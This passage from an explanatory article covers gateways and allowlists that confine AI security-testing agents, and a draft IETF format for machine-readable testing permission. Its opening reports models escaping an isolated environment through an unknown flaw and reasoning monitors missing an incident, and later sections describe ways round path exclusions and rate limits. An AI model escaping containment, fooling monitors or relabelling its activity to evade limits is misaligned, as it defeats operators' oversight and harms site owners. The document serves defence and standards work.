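The boundary may also not be where the operator thinks it is. Anthropic believed that its exercises had no internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in a later AISI exercise, which ran with the internet off, gave two models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. Operators can catch some of these errors before each run by trying to reach a test server of their own that should be off limits.

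A capable agent might attack the gateway itself. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw before they reached Hugging Face. So the gateway should run on a separate machine, with no login that the agent could use to edit the allowlist.

The gateway also shouldn't accept the agent's explanation of why a request is fine. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behavior. A gateway that only compares an address with a list doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't change the result.

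None of this helps if the allowlist is wrong. Suppose the operator's software builds the list from the shop's HackerOne records and treats `eligible_for_submission` as permission to test. The field is true for help.example.com, so the software adds the support site to the list. The site could also be added by mistake because the software expanded a wildcard too far, or because a person saw the shop's name on the site and assumed the shop ran it.

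The gateway would then check every request to the support site, look up its address, limit requests to two per second and log each one as permitted. A model given the instruction "do not test it" might have held back, but the gateway does not process that instruction. Unless someone compared the list with the original policy, the company that hosts the support site would probably be the first to discover the mistake.

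## September 2026: a draft standard for testing permission

The operator's allowlist in the last example went wrong because HackerOne's scope records have a field for accepting reports but none for permitting tests. On 1 September 2026, Behring and Berg published a proposal for a file format with separate fields for the two. A website's owner would publish the file, and an agent would check each planned test against it in 15 steps. Two agents that followed the steps correctly would get the same answer.

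The format can permit tests only on targets with an ordinary web address. An organization can also list products, such as a phone app or a router, but listing a product means only that researchers may report flaws in it.

### Status and software

Behring and Berg, who work for the German company Skalvar Technologies, wrote the proposal as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Under the standard notice on such drafts, readers should cite them only as "work in progress". The draft is version 00 and expires on 5 March 2027. No later version seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The details may well change, as they did between drafts of security.txt.

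The project already has automated tests for the draft's 71 requirements and a TypeScript reference implementation that runs them. The implementation evaluates a policy but doesn't download anything, so an agent's developer would have to write the download code and its security checks. The project's command-line tool and website still work as they did in earlier 0.x releases, and a 0.x file does not count as a version 1 policy. Behring and Berg don't name any implementation by others or any organization that has published a policy in the format.

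The proposal also needs a new security.txt field, CVD-Policy, which an expert must review before IANA registers it. IANA's *security.txt Fields* (2021) lists Foudil and Shafranovich, who wrote the security.txt specification, as the experts. The registry already includes one later field, CSAF, that links to a JSON file about an organization's security advisories, so CVD-Policy would not be the first field to link to machine-readable data.

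### How an agent finds the policy

An agent that wants to test shop.example.com first fetches security.txt from that exact host. The file must have a valid contact, an expiry date in the future and a single CVD-Policy line with the address of the JSON policy. The agent must not guess an address if the line is missing, and it must reject the file if there are two lines instead of picking one.

Many existing files have no expiry date or have expired, so they would fail here even if their owners added the new line. A person can often still use the email address in an expired file, but an agent could not rely on the file for any permission.

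If the file passes, the agent has what Behring and Berg call authority, which is evidence that this host's own security.txt file points to this policy. The policy can be on another company's server, such as a bounty platform's, but hosting it gives that company no authority over the shop. The agent can't combine the shop's evidence with a policy it found elsewhere.

The shop's server might redirect the request for security.txt to example.com. The agent may follow the redirect, but the file there must list the shop.example.com address under Canonical. The authority still applies only to shop.example.com, where the request started.

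The agent then downloads the policy over an encrypted connection, without automatically sending cookies or login details. Anyone can read the policy because its address is in a public file, so the format doesn't suit private bounty programs, whose scopes are confidential.

### The shop's rules as data

In the draft format, the invented shop's policy from the first section could look like this:

```json
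{
  "cvd_policy": 1,
  "last_updated": "2026-10-01T08:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2027-03-31T08:00:00Z",
  "organization": { "name": "Example Shop" },
  "contact": { "channels": ["mailto:security@example.com"] },
  "research": { "posture": "limited" },
  "reporting_scope": {
    "web": [
      { "id": "shop", "state": "in", "host": "shop.example.com",
        "schemes": ["https"], "path_prefix": "/",
        "include_subdomains": false },
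      { "id": "checkout", "state": "in", "host": "shop.example.com",
        "schemes": ["https"], "path_prefix": "/checkout",
        "include_subdomains": false },
      { "id": "help", "state": "in", "host": "help.example.com",
        "schemes": ["https"], "path_prefix": "/",
        "include_subdomains": false }
    ]
  },
  "testing": {
    "rules": [
      { "id": "by-hand", "activity": "manual_testing",
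        "state": "permitted", "target_ids": ["shop"] },
      { "id": "scan", "activity": "automated_scanning",
        "state": "permitted", "target_ids": ["shop"],
        "conditions": { "max_requests_per_second": 2,
                        "max_concurrent_requests": 2 } },
      { "id": "no-fuzzing", "activity": "fuzzing",
        "state": "prohibited", "target_ids": ["checkout"] }
    ]
  },
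  "reporting": {
    "requested_fields": ["affected_asset", "description"],
    "proof_of_exploitation": "not_requested"
  }
}
```

The `reporting_scope` part lists the places the shop accepts reports about, and the `testing` part lists what people may do there. The shop accepts reports about help.example.com but doesn't permit tests there, because the site has an entry in `reporting_scope` but no rule in `testing`. On HackerOne, the shop needed a sentence of free text to make that distinction. If the shop left out `testing` altogether, it would permit no tests anywhere.

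The checkout has its own entry because each rule applies to a whole entry. A page such as /checkout/payment matches both the "shop" and "checkout" entries, so an agent has to apply the rules for both.

The `posture` field summarizes the shop's attitude toward testing as `open`, `limited`, `report_only` or `prohibited`. Even under `open`, an agent may test only what a rule permits. A policy with the posture `report_only` or `prohibited` can't include a rule that permits testing, and software must reject a file that does.

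Two of the shop's sentences don't fit the format. "Any system that carries our name" has no equivalent, so the shop has to list its hosts. The instruction to stop after seeing customer data has no field either. The shop could put it in a free-text `statement`, but that text has no effect on evaluation. The closest field, `proof_of_exploitation`, indicates whether the shop wants proof of a flaw. Even its most permissive value, `requested_if_safe`, is not a request for access to other people's data.

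The stop instruction therefore has to stay in the shop's prose policy, which an agent still has to read. Behring and Berg give no rule for conflicts between the prose and the JSON file, so the safe course for an agent is to do only what both allow.

Software must also reject a policy that contains an unknown field outside the extensions section. Otherwise, if the shop misspelled `max_requests_per_second`, a program that skipped unknown fields would ignore the speed limit. Misspelled fields are common in security.txt files, where the usual result is a missing contact or key.

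A policy is also invalid if a name appears twice in the same JSON object. If a rule's state is first "prohibited" and then "permitted", many programs keep only the last value without a warning, while others may keep the first, so two agents could reach opposite conclusions from the same file.

### Activities and conditions

A rule permits or prohibits one activity. The draft has four core activities:

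| Activity | Meaning | Limits that a permission must include |
|---|---|---|
| `manual_testing` | Investigation that someone starts manually, if no other activity describes it better | None |
| `automated_scanning` | Automated detection or checking of flaws | Request rate and simultaneous requests |
| `fuzzing` | Automated sending of generated or altered inputs | Request rate and simultaneous requests |
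| `credential_testing` | Testing with accounts that the researcher controls or the owner provides | Request rate, simultaneous requests and test accounts only |

Credential testing doesn't include trying stolen passwords or trying common passwords on many accounts. An owner who wants to permit those would need to define a new activity.

The fourth condition, besides request rate, simultaneous requests and test accounts, concerns the user agent, the line in which software identifies itself to a website. It must contain a specified piece of text, such as the draft's example, "security-research". This helps the owner's engineers recognize a test in their logs. But the text is public, so an attacker could add it too and hope the engineers ignore the traffic.

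The agent has to provide a planned value for each condition in the rule. A missing value counts as a failure, so an agent that plans two requests per second but doesn't specify how many will run at once gets no permission to scan the shop. An unknown condition makes the whole policy invalid.

The check covers only the plan, so an agent could promise two requests per second, receive a positive result and then send fifty. The operator still needs a gateway like the one in the previous section to enforce the plan.

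### The 15 steps

Before the first step, the software checks that the target is a valid web address. If it isn't, the software returns an error instead of a status. Otherwise it goes through the steps in order and stops at the first status it reaches.

| Step | What the software does | Status if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the JSON and looks for duplicate names | `invalid-policy` |
| 2 | Checks the format version | `invalid-policy` if it is missing or not a whole number; `unsupported-policy` if it is an unknown whole number |
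| 3 | Checks that the required fields are present and no unknown ones are | `invalid-policy` |
| 4 | Checks that the contents make sense, for example that rules refer to existing entries | `invalid-policy` |
| 5 | Checks the expiry date | `invalid-policy` |
| 6 | Checks that it understands all critical extensions and the requested activity | `unsupported-policy` |
| 7 | Checks that it has authority evidence for this policy | `authority-not-established` |
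| 8 | Checks that the target's host is exactly the host in that evidence | `authority-not-established` |
| 9 | Collects all scope entries that match the target | None |
| 10 | Looks for a matching `out` entry, or for the lack of any `in` entry | `not-covered` |
| 11 | Checks whether the posture is `report_only` or `prohibited` | `publisher-stated-prohibited` |
| 12 | Collects all rules for this activity that apply to the target | None |
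| 13 | Looks for a rule that prohibits the activity | `publisher-stated-prohibited` |
| 14 | Looks for a rule that permits it and checks the conditions | `not-covered` if there is no such rule; `conditions-not-satisfied` if none has all its conditions met |
| 15 | Finds at least one permitting rule with all its conditions met | `publisher-stated-permitted` |

Of the seven statuses, only `publisher-stated-permitted` establishes testing permission. The other six still help an operator choose a response. After `conditions-not-satisfied`, the agent can slow down and try again. After `authority-not-established`, the operator could ask the owner to add a file to the host. After `publisher-stated-prohibited`, the agent should leave the target alone.

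The status `not-covered` is less helpful because it applies both to hosts the owner has marked `out` and to hosts the owner never mentioned. An operator who wanted to ask owners about unmentioned hosts would need more detailed output to avoid asking about excluded ones. Software may provide those details, but each implementation can word them differently.

The software checks whether a policy has authority over the shop before it looks at any rules, so a stranger's policy on an unrelated website can't produce a `publisher-stated-prohibited` result for the shop either.

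### Three planned tests

Suppose an agent plans to scan shop.example.com/products at three requests per second, one at a time. The policy is valid and current, and the authority evidence comes from the same host. The "shop" entry matches, the posture is `limited`, and no rule prohibits scanning. At step 14, the software compares the planned rate with the limit of two requests per second and returns `conditions-not-satisfied`. If the agent lowers its rate to two, it returns `publisher-stated-permitted`. Behring and Berg include a case with the same numbers in their test suite.

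Paths are less obvious. An entry for /api covers /api/v1 but not /apix, because the next character after the prefix has to be a slash. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix changes the result again:

| Path | Matches `/api` | Matches `/api/` |
|---|---|---|
| /api | Yes | No |
| /api/ | Yes | Yes |
| /api/v1 | Yes | Yes |
| /apix | No | No |

This is a small loss for an inclusion, since an agent would skip one page. It is riskier for an exclusion. If an owner excludes /admin/ on a host that is otherwise in scope, /admin without the trailing slash remains in scope, and on many sites that is the login page.

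The matching is also case-sensitive and doesn't decode percent-encoded characters, so /%61dmin does not match an exclusion for /admin. Many web servers would treat the two as the same page, since %61 encodes the letter "a". Testers often try such spellings to get around access controls, so an agent may well produce them. An operator's gateway should decode the path before applying an exclusion.

The third test shows how authority limits a wildcard-like entry. Suppose example.com publishes a policy that permits manual testing, with `include_subdomains` set to true. An agent checks whether it may test api.example.com, which has no security.txt file. If the agent has no authority evidence, the evaluation ends at step 7. If it supplies the evidence from example.com, the evaluation ends at step 8 because the hosts differ. In both cases the status is `authority-not-established`, and the software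 never evaluates `include_subdomains`.

If api.example.com published its own security.txt file with a link to the same policy, the test would be permitted. `include_subdomains` is meant to let one entry serve many hosts that have each linked to the policy. When it is true, an entry covers the named host and every subdomain level beneath it. The same rule applies to exclusions, and it removes most of the ambiguity of an asterisk.

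### Prohibitions that always win

If a target matches both an `in` and an `out` entry, the `out` entry wins. If one rule permits an activity and another prohibits it, the prohibition wins. The order in the file makes no difference, and neither does how specific the entries are.

Under Yandex's instructions for agents, by contrast, the more specific rule takes precedence.

| Conflict | Behring and Berg | Yandex |
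|---|---|---|
| General permission, specific ban | The ban wins | The ban wins |
| General ban, specific permission | The ban wins | The permission wins |
| Unclear which rule is more specific | The ban wins | The agent has to judge |

The difference matters when an owner wants an exception to a ban. Suppose a company wants researchers to test only /api on example.com. Under Yandex's rule, it could ban testing of the whole site and then permit it for /api. In the draft format, the ban would cancel the permission, so the company would have to leave out the ban and list only /api as in scope. This works because anything it doesn't list is closed to testing.

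Some exceptions are harder to rewrite. Yandex prohibits scanning third-party services unless the vendor's own bounty policy allows it, but a prohibition in the draft format can't have conditions. Yandex also determines whether a service belongs to a third party by who owns its IP address, and the format has no rule that depends on the address behind a host name.

The draft's approach is clearly better for software. A program can find a prohibition without understanding why the owner wrote it, but deciding which of two sentences is more specific takes judgment. Mistakes also do less harm under the draft's approach. An owner who writes too broad a ban loses some useful tests, whereas an agent that wrongly treats a permission as more specific sends requests the owner has forbidden.

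### A file on every host

Authority covers only one exact host, so an agent would no longer have to judge claims about third parties, such as the shop's claim that its payment partner at pay.example.net had agreed to testing. The evidence comes from the shop's host rather than the target host, so the status is `authority-not-established`. The partner can still permit testing by publishing a security.txt file that links to a policy.

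The same rule is a burden for programs that use wildcards. Yandex lists 14 wildcards in its main scope, from `*.yandex.ru` to `*.band.link`. It could turn them into 14 scope entries, but each host they cover would also need its own security.txt file before an agent could test it.

This may take less work than it sounds, because many organizations route their websites through a shared front-end server, which could return the same security.txt file for every host. But if the file has a Canonical field, it needs a Canonical line for each host, because one of the lines must match the address the agent requested. The IETF recommends a Canonical field in signed files, so an organization that signs its file and follows that advice would have to maintain a full list of its hosts.

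A wildcard is useful partly because it covers hosts that the owner has forgotten. These old, neglected systems are a good place to look for flaws, but they are also the least likely to get a new file. An agent that relied on the format would skip all of them, while a human hunter on the same program could test them under the wildcard.

Address ranges are a bigger problem because the format accepts only single IP addresses. HackerOne's example range, 172.200.0.0/16, would need 65,536 scope entries, and each address would have to serve a security.txt file over an encrypted connection.

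The exact-host rule also leaves a gap because it applies to hostnames rather than machines. If shop.example.com is a rented shop on a hosting company's servers, the shop's operator may be able to publish a valid security.txt file there. An agent would then get a positive result and test software that belongs to the hosting company. Conversely, some hosting services put an identical security.txt file on their customers' sites. If one of these services added a CVD-Policy line to that file, it would establish authority for all those sites, whether or not the customers had agreed to tests.

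A dishonest owner could exploit the same gap by registering a domain, publishing a policy that allows a thousand requests per second, and then pointing the domain at a hospital's server. The evidence and the target would still have the same host name, so the evaluation would succeed and the hospital would receive the traffic. An agent that required valid certificates would detect this on an encrypted connection, but a policy can also allow unencrypted connections.

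Behring and Berg recommend defenses against address changes when software downloads a policy, but not when the agent later runs its tests. An agent could protect itself by fetching the security.txt file again from the address it is about to test.

### Where an autonomous agent fits

A testing agent might scan a site, send odd inputs to a search box, log in with a test account and then look for a way to combine what it found. No single activity in the format describes all of these steps. The software evaluates one activity at a time, so the agent would have to decide which activity its next action belongs to, and the software's result depends on that choice.

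Under the invented shop's policy, an agent that calls its work `automated_scanning` must stay within two requests per second, but one that calls the same work `manual_testing` has no limit, because the shop didn't set one and the format doesn't require one. The draft defines manual testing as "manually initiated investigation", and an operator could argue that typing a command to start the agent is manual initiation.

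This argument is weak for most of an agent's work, because manual testing applies only if no more specific activity does, and "automated detection or vulnerability checking" describes a testing agent fairly well. But an owner who permits automated scanning may be thinking of older tools that run a fixed list of checks. The format lets owners reduce the risk by adding rate limits to the rule for manual testing too.

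The format also has no field for whether a person must watch the agent. Of the items in the first section, it covers reports, assets and activities but not unattended use. Marro and colleagues' agent-permissions.json, which is meant for ordinary web tasks, has a setting for human approval.

An owner could add one as an extension, but would have to mark it as critical because it changes what the policy permits. Software that doesn't understand a critical extension must return `unsupported-policy`, so nearly all tools would get no permission until their developers added support. Defining a separate activity for autonomous agents and prohibiting it would not stop an agent that requested `automated_scanning`, because the agent would never collect the rule for the new activity.

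Behring and Berg have put off creating a shared registry of activities and extensions until people deploy extensions that work together. Without a registry, ten owners might define ten different extensions for the same requirement. Adding a core field for unattended testing in the next version would be simpler.

Agents that don't support the new field will skip it, as the IETF requires, and never see the policy. An owner would therefore have to keep every rule in the prose policy too, and the two texts will probably come to differ as people update one and forget the other.

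### More traffic and more names

An owner might worry that a clear, machine-readable permission will attract too many agents. Today an agent's operator may hesitate over an ambiguous policy or skip the program. With the draft format, software could search the web for policies that permit scanning, and a hundred agents could start scanning the same site in one night.

The format's main protection is that owners who permit scanning or fuzzing must limit the request rate and the number of simultaneous requests. They can set a rate below one request per second, such as 0.1, or one request every ten seconds. But the software checks each plan against the limit separately, so a hundred operators could each get a positive result for two requests per second and together send the shop 200 per second. The format has no limit on total traffic, no field for permitted hours and no rule for agents that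 share an operator.

An owner who gets too much traffic can withdraw the permission by changing the file, but saved copies may remain in use. Software must stop relying on a policy when either the policy or the security.txt file expires, but it doesn't have to check for changes before then. The draft's example policy is valid for six months, so an agent could in theory keep testing for months after the owner changed it. An owner could limit this delay by having a program renew the file every day with an expiry date one day ahead.

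Owners of small websites can reasonably worry about traffic, but they can choose `report_only` or leave out the testing rules. For large programs that already allow automated tools, the required limits are an improvement on the many policies that set no numeric limit.

A policy can also reveal names an organization would prefer to keep private, such as those of test systems. Behring and Berg acknowledge this and advise publishers to include only information they intend to make public. They also recommend using a shared contact address instead of an employee's.

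That advice is easy to follow for systems that the organization wants tested, since a public program has to name them anyway. Exclusions seem harder, because excluding payroll-test.example.com from an entry that covers all subdomains would mean publishing its name. Under the exact-host rule, the owner can avoid this by not putting a CVD-Policy line on that host. An agent then gets `authority-not-established` and can't test it. This protects only against agents that follow the format. A human researcher or an older agent that read the program's wildcard would still consider the host in scope.

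Researchers also give away some information when they fetch a policy, because the server keeps a record that lets the owner see who may be about to test. Behring and Berg advise owners against using individual web addresses or tokens that would let them track researchers.

### Why a positive result is still not authorization

The best result has a deliberately cautious name, `publisher-stated-permitted`. Under the draft, software must not present its main result as a yes-or-no value called "allowed", "authorized" or "safe". Calling it "authorized" would suggest that the software had settled a legal question, when it had only found a statement and checked it against a plan.

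The software can't check who made the statement. An intruder who controls shop.example.com can publish a policy for it with valid authority. So can an employee who has access to the web server but no power to consent to tests on the company's behalf. Behring and Berg recommend independent confirmation for decisions with serious consequences. An operator could ask the company directly or compare the file with the program's page on a bounty platform.

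The software also can't account for the law where the researcher lives, the company's contracts or the rights of a hosting provider. The draft leaves these for the researcher to assess, along with the risk of causing damage.

The format has no field for safe harbor, so an owner who wants to promise not to sue researchers can't do so in any part of the file that software evaluates. HackerOne's program records show whether a program has adopted the platform's standard safe harbor. A similar field would help an agent find programs that make such a promise, though it wouldn't prove that the promise was binding. Behring and Berg may have left the field out to avoid suggesting that software can determine legal protection.

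The statement still has some legal value despite the disclaimer. Under British law, for example, it matters whether someone had consent for access "of the kind in question", and a rule that permits automated scanning of a named host describes a kind of access quite precisely. A researcher who relied on the rule in good faith would probably be in a better position than one who relied on a policy that didn't mention automation.

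That researcher would need a record of the policy at the time. Behring and Berg recommend saving the exact policy, when and how the software retrieved it, the time and result of the evaluation, and the rules that the plan satisfied. If the owner later changes the policy, the old record should stay the same. The operator should also save the prose policy, since any safe harbor will be there, and check whether its wording covers tests by software.
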